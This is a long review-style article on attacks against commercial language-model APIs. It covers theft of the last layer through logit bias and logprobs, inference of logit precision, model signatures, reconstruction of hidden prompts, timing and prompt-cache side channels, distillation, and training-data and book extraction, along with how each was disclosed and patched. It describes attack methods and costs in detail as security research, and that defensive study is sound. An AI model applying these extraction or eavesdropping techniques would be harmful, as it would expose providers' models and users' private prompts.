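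In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer who sorts news headlines into categories such as "Art" and "Sports" asks OpenAI to let users choose which tokens the API returns logprobs for. A reply guesses that OpenAI deliberately prevents this to keep its models from being stolen. The guess is reasonable, because a customer who could name any token could collect logprobs for the whole vocabulary, a few tokens at a time, which would make the cheap attack possible again.

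The longer list of 20 logprobs makes up for part of the loss, because it is enough for a classifier whose categories are all among the model's 20 most likely answers. It doesn't help other classifiers.

### Defences that would prevent the attack

Removing logit bias altogether is the simplest prevention, but customers use the option for ordinary purposes. OpenAI's help page shows how to steer a recipe away from the word "pot", and the developer who asked Google for the option wanted to ban certain words and force yes-or-no answers. Researchers have used logit bias to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues also warn that removing it may not be enough, because a customer who can set any temperature, or limit the model to its k most likely tokens, might be able to infer logits from a long series of queries.

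A provider could instead offer a block-list of tokens the model must not write. This would let customers ban words, and it would stop the attack because blocking the top token reveals which token comes next but not how far behind it is. However, a block-list can't raise a word's probability, and it can't easily restrict a model to five letters, since the customer would have to block nearly all of the other 100,000 tokens.

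Changing the architecture would remove the cause of the leak, which is that the logits are confined to a small set of directions. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the last layer in two, with a nonlinear function in between, and making the new middle vector longer than the vocabulary. With a 100,000-token vocabulary, the second of these layers would need more than 10 billion weights (100,000 × 100,000), compared with about 205 million in the ordinary last layer of a 2,048-dimensional model. Finlayson and colleagues point to more efficient designs that perform well, but a provider would have to train a new model to use one.

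Such a design would also fix a side effect of the short hidden vector. If a token's row in the output projection matrix is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits. That logit can never be the highest, so the model can never produce the token at a temperature of zero. Finlayson and colleagues note that an outsider can find these tokens from the same outputs that reveal the last layer.

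Carlini and colleagues showed with GPT-2 Small that fake dimensions can disguise the true width of a trained model. They added 256 columns to its last layer, orthogonal to the real ones, and appended 256 random numbers to each hidden vector. The added columns were large enough to look genuine but too small to noticeably affect the model's answers.

This defence hides little besides one number. The attacker still recovers the real directions, mixed with the fake ones. The provider would also have to use the same random numbers each time it receives the same prompt. Otherwise, two answers to that prompt would differ only along the fake directions, and an attacker could identify those directions by subtracting one answer from the other.

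### Defences that raise the price

Adding noise to the logits blurs the sharp drop in singular values that reveals the hidden dimension. Enough noise would stop the attack, but it would also make the model's answers worse and its logprobs less reliable. In a preliminary experiment, Carlini and colleagues added noise of various strengths to the logits of GPT-2, ada and babbage and measured the error in the stolen layer. They used the same noise for repeated prompts so that an attacker couldn't average it away. They didn't measure how much the noise damaged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether any level of noise would protect a model without making its output unacceptably worse.

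A limit on the number of biased queries for each prompt would stop an attacker from collecting enough logits. When a query reveals five logits, hiding any dimension up to 8,192 means allowing at most 1,638 biased queries per prompt (8,192 ÷ 5). The provider can't base the limit on the model's real dimension without revealing it. The provider would also have to record every customer's prompts and count them across accounts, since an attacker could open several. Carlini and colleagues consider such a shared record a serious privacy risk, partly because a customer who reached the limit early could infer that someone else had been sending the same prompt.

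OpenAI's change makes this kind of limit more practical. At 3.7 queries per logit, an attacker would need about 30,000 queries to get 8,192 logits from one prompt. A provider could therefore set the limit 18 times higher for the same protection, and few ordinary customers would reach it.

A provider can also look for suspicious accounts, such as one that sends millions of short, unrelated prompts and biases one group of tokens after another. This leaves every feature in place for honest customers. Attackers can adapt, but the longer attack's 16 million queries should be harder to pass off as normal use than one million.

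## What the remaining logprobs and response times still reveal, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, OpenAI stopped customers from using logit bias to expose hidden logprobs, but its API continued to return the logprobs of the most likely tokens. Those few logprobs and the response times still reveal something about a model.

### Which models still return logprobs

In July 2025, Google announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Later that year, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* overlooked Google and described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that gave customers logprobs, and then only on a handful of models.

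Google has since withdrawn logprobs from its newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that logprobs requests to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews stopped working on the day of the post. Someone replied that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too. But J_Kvt, writing after Gemini 3.6 Flash came out, still got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash and learned that their absence from Gemini 3 models was intentional.

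OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have not offered logprobs since the first of them, o1-preview, according to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Customers can switch the reasoning off on some later models, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives this as that model's default. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tried several of these models and got mixed results:

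| Model | What developers received |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Logprobs of up to five candidates for each token |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex | The chosen token's logprob, but a server error on asking for two or more candidates |
| GPT-5.4 | The same error at first, later up to 20 candidates |
| GPT-5.4 mini | A server error on asking for 20 candidates |

A server error looks more like a fault than a policy, since OpenAI's API has a specific message for refusing logprobs. An attacker who needs logprobs is mostly limited to older models and to the newer OpenAI models that still return some logprobs when reasoning is off.

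Logit bias is also still partly available. OpenAI's current help page offers it on "supported Chat Completions models" without listing them. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, one developer found that the bias had no effect on the answer if the request also set a temperature. If that is still true, it hinders attacks that don't use logprobs, because they need both a bias and a temperature of zero.

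### Twenty logprobs and the precision of the logits

Twenty logprobs from a single request are enough to work out the number format in which a provider computes its logits. Zhang, Rando and colleagues did this for OpenAI and Google models in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper for ICLR 2026.

A computer can store only certain numbers, and the spacing between them depends on the format. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. BF16 uses 16, which saves memory and time, but between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of 1/128. The logprobs an API returns don't fall on these values, because softmax subtracts ln N, which is not itself one of them, from every logit. The method searches for a number that, when added to all 20 logprobs, turns each into a value that a coarse format such as BF16 can represent.

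Suppose a number format could hold only multiples of 0.25, and a model gave three tokens the logits 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75. Here ln N is 2.778, so the API would return −0.528, −1.278 and −2.028. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but all three become multiples when 2.778 is added to each. If the third logit had been 0.8125, adding the same number to each value could not have made all three multiples of 0.25, because the second and third logits would differ by 0.6875.

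Real formats take more work, since their values lie farther apart as the numbers get larger. But the first logprob must come from one of BF16's 65,536 possible values, so there are at most that many numbers to try, and each of the other 19 logprobs rules out more. A BF16 logit has roughly a one-in-32 chance of also fitting an 8-bit format, so the probability that all 20 would fit by coincidence is about 10⁻³⁰.

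Zhang, Rando and colleagues found FP32 logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. For each model, at least 97 of 100 prompts indicated the same precision. The BF16 results are more convincing, because a provider that computed logits in BF16 and then rescaled them in FP32 would erase the BF16 pattern, and the method would identify the logits as FP32.

The leak reveals how a company runs its model, but not its weights, training text or prompts. Carlini and colleagues suggested in 2024 that knowing how a provider stores its weights could help fully determine a stolen last layer, but a provider can store weights in one format and compute logits in another. Adding a little random noise to the logprobs would stop the method.

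Customers can use the same logprobs to monitor a provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a statistical test that detects unannounced model changes from the logprobs of a single output token and is cheap enough to run regularly.

### A signature in the shape of the outputs

Someone who can collect the logprobs of thousands of tokens learns more. In most models, all the logits lie on one ellipsoid, which the more expensive version of the last-layer attack recovers. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes using this ellipsoid to identify which model produced an output.

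Take a model with three tokens and hidden vectors of length 1 that have two entries. Its logit for "mat" is three times the first entry, its logit for "sofa" is the second entry, and its logit for "roof" is always 0. The hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) gives logits of 1.8, 0.8 and 0. The squares of the two entries always add up to 1, so every output satisfies

(mat − roof)² ÷ 9 + (sofa − roof)² = 1,

which is the equation of an ellipse. Here the two terms are 0.36 and 0.64. The equation uses only differences between logits, so an outsider can check it with logprobs. For a second model that doubles the first entry instead of tripling it, the 9 becomes a 4. The same output then gives 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45, so it can't have come from the second model.

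The signature that Finlayson and colleagues described in 2024 relied only on the low rank of the outputs, which is easier to imitate than the ellipse. Anyone who has collected enough outputs can combine them into new ones that pass a rank test. For example, doubling the output above gives 3.6, 1.6 and 0, which passes that test but makes the left side of the ellipse equation 4 instead of 1.

The researchers compared outputs from four open models, Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss, after adjusting each output to fit the linear pattern of the model they were testing it against. Each output was always closest to the model that had produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from the last version saved before it.

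To forge an output, an attacker would apparently have to recover the ellipsoid first. Its equation has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients for a hidden dimension of d, or slightly fewer for models with LayerNorm, and each full output supplies one equation. Each output also takes about d logprobs to collect, so the cost grows with the cube of the hidden dimension. The paper gives these estimates at OpenAI's prices of September 2025:

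| Model | Hidden dimension | Outputs needed | Cost of collecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, if priced like GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

These prices are probably too low for OpenAI's present API, where an attacker must infer each logit from several biased queries. But the main obstacle is the time needed to fit the ellipsoid. The researchers timed the calculation on 64 processors for dimensions from 8 to 256 and extrapolated, as a rough guide, that it would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion weights. Their recovery succeeded on an open model with a million weights and a hidden dimension of 64.

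A recovered ellipsoid would reveal the last layer up to a rotation, but no published method can feasibly recover one from a model of commercial size, so the practical leak is the model's identity. That may help the public more than it hurts a provider. The researchers imagine a law requiring companies to deposit their ellipsoid with a trusted third party, who could then determine whether a disputed output came from the company's model. The scheme needs full logprobs, which providers are withdrawing. A cheat could also combine genuine logprobs saved from other answers into a text the model never wrote, so the third party would have to check that successive outputs belong together.

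### Hidden prompts from next-token probabilities

A model's probabilities for the next token depend on all the text before it, including instructions hidden from the user. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) used this to train a second model that reconstructs a prompt from the full list of next-token probabilities. The second model recovered about 27% of test prompts word for word from Llama 2 7B and 17% from the chat version.

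*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* improved on this with the low-rank structure behind the last-layer attack, which lets the attacker make do with about d logprobs per position. For gpt-3.5-turbo this means about 4,600 instead of 100,277. The saving lets the attacker use many positions of the answer, which helps because some words of the prompt leave a trace only after the model has written a sentence or two. The researchers trained their reconstructing model on two million prompts and the outputs that Llama 2 7B Chat gave for them. The table shows the share of new prompts that each method recovered exactly:

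| Type of prompt | Best earlier method using logprobs | Method using only the text of answers | New method, 64 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions similar to the training prompts | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| Programming requests | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Messages to an assistant | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |

Results were weaker on Llama 3 Instruct, which yielded 32.6% of the instructions and 5.1% of the messages to an assistant. Reconstructions of system prompts, the hidden text that an attacker would most want, were poor. On a BLEU scale from 0 to 100, two sets of them scored 7.7 and 10.8, compared with 79.4 for ordinary instructions. Training on 50 examples from the second set raised its score only to 16.4. The method also transferred poorly to models it had not trained on, and the text-only method did better on Mistral 7B Instruct.

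All of these tests used open models, where the researchers could see every probability. Running the attack on 16 positions of a single gpt-3.5-turbo answer through OpenAI's API would take about 270,000 queries, at 3.7 queries per logit. The attack also assumes that someone can set logit bias but can't see the prompt, which is unusual. The developer who sets these options normally wrote the system prompt, and the product's users get only text. The exceptions are products that pass the options on to their users, and any hidden text that the provider adds.

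So the March 2024 restrictions protect hidden prompts against this method by making the logprobs expensive to obtain, but not against the text-only method in the table or a user who persuades the model to repeat its instructions.

### The last layer since March 2024

Nobody appears to have published a recovery of a commercial model's last layer since March 2024. The ellipse paper still took its size for babbage-002 from Carlini and colleagues and its estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo from Finlayson and colleagues. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) lists no later recovery in its review of earlier work. This is only modest evidence that the restrictions have worked, because Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission for their attack, and a competitor who repeated it without permission would have no reason to publish.

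Chen and Gong recovered a complete last layer without logprobs, using only the tokens that a model chose under different biases. The model was tiny, with about 260,000 weights, a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64. The attack used 96 prompts and 1.37 million token choices, and its relative error was about four parts in a million. As in 2024, the result is the true matrix multiplied by an unknown matrix G.

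Chen and Gong also recovered the constant that ordinary softmax hides, which is new. In exact arithmetic, this constant affects neither the probabilities nor any biased choice. But computers round, and the rounding depends on how large the logits are, so the choices can reveal the original values. They tested this on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, running under three widely used open programs for serving language models (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp). They recovered the exact values for all 128 test prompts with each program. They didn't test a commercial API.

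Knowing this constant doesn't make a stolen last layer more useful for generating text, because the constant has no effect on the probabilities. The method also used more token choices than that of Carlini and colleagues, about 27 per logit compared with 3.7, though it measured the logits far more precisely. The software can remove the constant with little computation by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before it adds the bias. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed all 2,578 differences in token choice that had revealed the constant, and it didn't change the chosen token in any of 9,216 trials with random biases. Biased choices still reveal the differences between logits.

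### What response times reveal to an eavesdropper

Response time is a side channel, meaning that it leaks information outside the intended output. An attacker can exploit it without logprobs or logit bias, and the leaked information is usually a customer's.

Many providers speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, which takes far less time than generating them one by one. Suppose drafting and checking four tokens takes 60 milliseconds. If the large model accepts all four, the user gets four tokens in that time, and if it rejects the first, the user gets only one. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than surprising text. Encryption hides the words, but anyone on the same wireless network, or at the internet provider, can still record when each packet arrives.

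Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, measured how much response times reveal. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long to answer easy and hard requests, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on the easy ones. After timing a few hundred requests, an eavesdropper could tell with 94.7% accuracy whether someone had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones. Accuracy on Claude 3 Opus was at first only 60%, because Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens into one packet. The researchers reached 100% after using the size of each packet to work out how many tokens it held.

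Telling two known requests apart is an artificial task. On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr tried something closer to real surveillance:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or programming question | 79% | 82% | 50% |
| Language of the answer, out of ten | 49% | 48% | 10% |

This is enough to build a picture of a person over many conversations, but not to read any of them. The researchers also recovered phone and credit card numbers, but only from open systems they ran themselves, and under the much stronger assumption that an attacker can add text to a victim's messages and trigger many requests. Timing patterns also go out of date. After about a month, the attack on GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

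Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about the timing attack in January 2024 and Anthropic that April. Several companies had recently fixed a simpler leak, in which the size of each encrypted packet revealed the length of the token inside, but that fix didn't stop the timing attack. A provider could stop it by sending tokens at a steady pace, but customers would then lose part of the speed that speculative decoding gives them.

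### Cached prompts and other customers

Providers also cache prompts. When a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the software reuses the calculations for the shared part, so the answer starts sooner. If customers share a cache, a quick start can mean someone else recently sent the same opening text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They timed 250 of these second requests and 250 requests with entirely new letters, and reported caching only if a timing difference that large would arise without caching less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers. At seven, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, different customers shared a cache.

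At OpenAI, this affected an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for search. The company's chat model GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within one organization, as OpenAI's documentation said. The test also revealed that the embedding model was decoder-only, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. A cache can reuse the calculations for a shared opening only if each token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens, as in decoder-only models.

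A shared cache lets an attacker confirm a guess about what someone else sent. Gu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct unknown prompts one token at a time, but failed. They couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token, and each guess entered the cache, which spoiled any repeat measurement. The risk is greater for a standard form in which only a name or diagnosis varies, since the attacker then has a short list of guesses to try.

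At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues notified them, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between customers. Giving each organization its own cache removes the cause of this leak between organizations. It also keeps most of the time savings, because unrelated organizations seldom send prompts with the same long opening.

The separation depends on the provider knowing who its customers are. OpenRouter is a gateway, a company that passes its users' requests on to many providers, by default under its own account. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested three providers in November and December 2025. Customers who went to OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly had separate caches. Through OpenRouter, the same providers saw all its users as one organization, and the caches mixed:

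| Provider, reached through OpenRouter | Evidence of a cache shared between users |
|---|---|
| Groq | All the reported token counts showed cached text from another user |
| Fireworks | A clear difference in response times |
| OpenAI | 4.8% of requests reported cached text |

At Groq and OpenAI, the evidence came from a field in the API response that gives the number of cached tokens, which is easier to interpret than a response time. The OpenAI figure is small, but the prompts were thousands of random letters, so even one hit means users shared a cache. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider accounts through OpenRouter.

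Fahey warns that an attacker could go on to reconstruct other users' prompts token by token, citing a method that Gu and colleagues had tried without success. The demonstrated leak therefore again only lets an attacker confirm a guess. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025, and the company acknowledged it, but the paper doesn't mention a fix. A provider could solve the problem by letting gateways label each user and keeping a separate cache for each label.

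### Copying a model from its text

Someone who wants a model's abilities rather than its weights doesn't need logprobs or response times. In distillation, a developer sends a model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The new model acquires the original's behaviour, but it has its own architecture and weights, so it doesn't reveal the original's hidden dimension or last layer.

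Plain text is enough for this, although probabilities would be more efficient. Recall the model that gives "mat", "sofa" and "roof" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and suppose that the copy starts with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training on a sampled token gives an error of −ln q, where q is the probability the copy assigned to it. If the developer samples at a temperature of 1, the average error over many samples is

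0.665 × 0.693 + 0.245 × 1.204 + 0.090 × 1.609 = 0.90.

This is the same error the developer would calculate from the full list of probabilities. It is lowest, at 0.83, when the copy's probabilities equal the original's. Training on text therefore pushes the copy towards the same probabilities as training on logprobs, but with more noise. "Roof" turns up in about nine samples out of 100, so the copy needs many samples to learn the word's probability, which one set of logprobs would give directly.

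Withholding logprobs thus makes a copier buy more text, but it can't prevent copying, because the text is what customers pay for. A provider can still limit how much one account may buy, forbid copying in its terms of use, and look for accounts whose prompts seem designed to cover every skill. But a company ordering a hundred thousand worked answers to train a rival model may look much like one ordering them for a textbook.

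## Notice, patch and publication: what was fixed when each paper appeared

Researchers who find a leak in a commercial model usually tell the company first and publish later, so that it has time for a repair. The usual allowance is 90 days, a convention from software security. Both Nasr and colleagues and *Extracting books from production language models* cite the policy of Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters, for it. A software company can often rewrite faulty code in 90 days. An AI company can add a filter or change an API setting in that time, but it can hardly retrain a large model. Each of these four attacks therefore became public while its cause was still in place:

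| Attack | Notice | Vendor's change before publication | Publication | What the researchers knew was still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 30 August 2023, to OpenAI | Refusals in ChatGPT and, around the day of publication, an API filter for single repeated tokens | 28 November 2023 | Divergence and memorization |
| Repeated strings of several tokens | 24 January 2024, to OpenAI | A wider filter by 29 January, and a time limit on requests | 19 March 2024 | The same attack on other companies' models and open ones |
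| Theft of the last layer | December 2023, to every provider known to be vulnerable | Google, then OpenAI on 3 March 2024, limited the use of logprobs with logit bias | 11 March 2024 | Slower versions that need no logprobs |
| Extraction of books | 9 September 2025, to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI | No repair reported | January 2026, after the 90 days ended on 9 December | The same procedure, on some of the systems |

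### What the dates leave out

Nasr found the repeated-word behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on an unrelated paper. On 31 July the team matched the output to The Pile, and a month later it sent OpenAI a draft. OpenAI may have needed most of the 90-day disclosure period, or longer, to put its API filter in place. Breitenbach and Wood write in one passage that the filter came after the paper and in another that it was already running when the paper came out.

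Two journalists tried the attack around publication. ChatGPT refused the request from 404 Media. In The Decoder's test, described in *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, GPT-3.5 repeated the word endlessly through OpenAI's own API and leaked nothing, while GPT-4 blocked the request. But GPT-3.5 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, still stopped repeating it after a while and wrote random text. The journalist couldn't confirm that any of the text was training data, and one trial is weak evidence. The difference is plausible, though, because a filter is part of the software around a model, so a second company running the same weights needs its own filter.

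Dropbox's engineers reported their variant 16 days after first seeing it work. OpenAI asked them to wait 90 days, until 23 April, before publishing, but then let them publish on 19 March. They released the script they had used to search for effective strings and warned that the attack also works on open models. A business that runs an open model on its own machines has no vendor to patch it.

In the book case, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. The paper doesn't list xAI among them. On 29 November the researchers noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that had recited whole novels, from its chat application rather than fixing it. When the disclosure window closed ten days later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, but the paper doesn't name them, so readers can't tell which companies still had the problem.

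### The number one team withheld

At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues left the hidden dimensions of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo out of their paper and destroyed their data. Within days, Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of a third version's hidden dimension.

The estimate left at least two plausible widths, 4,096 and 4,608, so it didn't reveal the exact value. For a fixed number of layers, the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the larger value would mean a model about 27% bigger (1.125² ≈ 1.27). OpenAI could also have changed the width between versions. The September 2025 paper that proposed the ellipse signature still had to rely on the estimate, so the exact width had apparently stayed private for a year and a half.

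Keeping the figure secret was probably not worth much. Carlini and colleagues published the method and what it cost, and a determined competitor could have paid that even after the restrictions of March 2024. The agreement also could not keep the figure from all of OpenAI's competitors, because nine of the paper's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind.

The agreement kept one number out of the paper, but it secured OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI's models were the only production models that Carlini and colleagues could get advance permission to attack. Without the company's confirmation, nobody outside it could have known that the method gives the exact size of a large commercial model.

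Withholding the figures seems a fair trade while a model is in service. Carlini and colleagues could publish the sizes of ada and babbage because those models were no longer in service, and the same reason now applies to the withheld figures because gpt-3.5-turbo's shutdown date has passed.

### Publishing after a partial fix

Carlini and colleagues defend publication by arguing that a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that malicious people are likely to find a simple attack themselves. Their own case supports this argument well. While they were keeping the attack quiet, Finlayson and colleagues were using it to collect outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024. OpenAI had known of the leak since the previous December and had not yet closed it.

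The repeated-word attack is weaker support for the argument. By October 2023, Dropbox's engineers had traced the odd behaviour to repeated tokens but had not recognized any training data in the output, so potential attackers did learn something new from publication.

The main argument for holding back is that publishing an attack invites variants that the patch doesn't cover. Dropbox engineers found one 41 days after the paper appeared. They reported it and OpenAI closed the gap, so in that instance publication helped the defence. But a thief could have used the same paper to find the gap in December and kept it secret. The four accounts describe attacks only by researchers, which is weak reassurance because thieves don't publish their attacks.

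Supporters of fixed deadlines also expect them to force repairs. OpenAI's first filter appeared around the day of publication, and its change to logprobs came eight days before the paper on the last layer. Both dates are consistent with a company acting as a deadline nears, though outsiders can see only when a change takes effect, not when work on it began. The other two cases fit this idea less well. OpenAI answered Dropbox almost at once, three months before the deadline, but it only had to widen an existing rule. In the book case, the attack still worked after the deadline passed. Deadlines seem to help most when the company has an easy change available.

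Publication also warns people whom the researchers can't notify, such as everyone who has downloaded an open model. Nasr and colleagues sent early drafts to the makers of the open models they had tested, and Carlini and colleagues wrote to several providers that weren't vulnerable, in case a variant worked on them. But a warning doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Google employees had written much of the repeated-word paper, yet Nasr and colleagues could still extract a little training text from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released after the paper appeared.

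The harm a partly fixed leak can do depends on what can be extracted. Getting Claude to recite a whole novel usually cost more than $100, and the book study quotes an earlier remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". The researchers released full comparisons for only two novels, both in the public domain. Publishing the procedure exposed little that a pirate couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere, and it gave courts and authors evidence they had lacked.

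Contact details are a harder case because the notice went to OpenAI, not to the people whose email addresses and phone numbers ChatGPT printed, and those people could not patch anything themselves. One could argue for a longer delay on their behalf, but a delay would also have left them exposed to anyone who found the attack independently, without the filters that came around the time of publication. On balance, the four cases favour publishing after a fixed period, most clearly for the last layer, where a second team had already found the same leak.

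Publishing a weak measurement can also mislead readers. In March 2026, before the release of the study that fine-tuned models to recite books, Cooper told its lead author privately that the paper needed to discuss what the experiments cost. The paper appeared without a cost, and in September Cooper published the criticism of its five-word matches, describing this as a form of responsible disclosure. Anyone who cited the 85 to 90% figure before the November revision could not see how little of it came from long passages.

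### What a retest would need

A company can say that an attack no longer works, and usually nobody outside can tell whether the leak has shrunk. To find out, a tester would have to repeat the original measurement and then try to get round the patch:

| Attack | Measure to repeat | Original cost | Variants to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | Number of different 50-token passages found in a large corpus of web text | $200 | Other words, strings of several tokens, other hosts of the same model |
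| Fine-tuning | Share of output tokens in such passages | $3 to $30 for the tuning | Other training texts |
| Last layer | Hidden dimension, compared with the true one | $200 to $800 for gpt-3.5-turbo | Methods without logprobs |
| Books | nv-recall | $1.37 to $119.97 for one novel | Later starting points, retries after a refusal |

Some of the materials go out of date. Nasr and colleagues built their corpus from datasets that were public in 2023, so it would miss anything a newer model had memorized from later text. Each new generation of models also needs a newer control book, because training data from 2026 may include the novel that served as a control in 2025.

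The budget should appear in tokens and requests as well as dollars, because prices change. It also has to be large enough for a clean result to be informative. If a tester collects n independent outputs and finds no copied passage, the leak rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 0.05. For 1,000 outputs the limit is 0.3%, which doesn't rule out the 0.29% that Nasr and colleagues measured for the aligned gpt-3.5-turbo before they fine-tuned it, and that model turned out to hold a great deal of training text. With 3,750 outputs, the number they used for Gemini, the limit falls to 0.08%, but an attacker who sent a million requests could still collect up to 800 passages.

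A single run is not enough, because results vary with the repeated word and even between identical requests. Testers should fix the settings in advance, repeat each run, and report the failures along with the best result. The book study mostly reports its best run for each model, which is reasonable for showing that extraction is possible but would make it hard to tell a real change from luck.

A much cheaper first check of the last-layer patch is to send the same prompt twice, once with a bias on some token and once without, and compare the logprobs. If they match apart from small random variation, OpenAI's change of March 2024 is still in force. If the bias affects the logprobs, the cheap attack is possible again. The check takes two requests and could run every day, but it doesn't measure whether the methods without logprobs have become cheaper. Measuring that would take millions of queries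 and probably the provider's permission.

Timing matters because the old version soon disappears. A tester needs results from the same model before and after the patch to see what the patch did, and from its successor to see whether the problem returned. The model and the software around it can change without notice, which is why Ahmed and colleagues confined their experiments to about a month. Retesting after every release and every filter change would catch a leak that came back. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* also recommends that companies separately test the model before alignment, the aligned model and the finished product, and bring in outside testers. Usually only the company can test the model before alignment.

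Google comes closest to this in public. The repeated-token test in its Gemini 2.5 report used as many outputs as Nasr and colleagues had collected from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so readers can compare the two generations. Google also checked the outputs against its real training data, which outsiders can't do. But it tested only its own models and left out attack variants that appeared after 2023.
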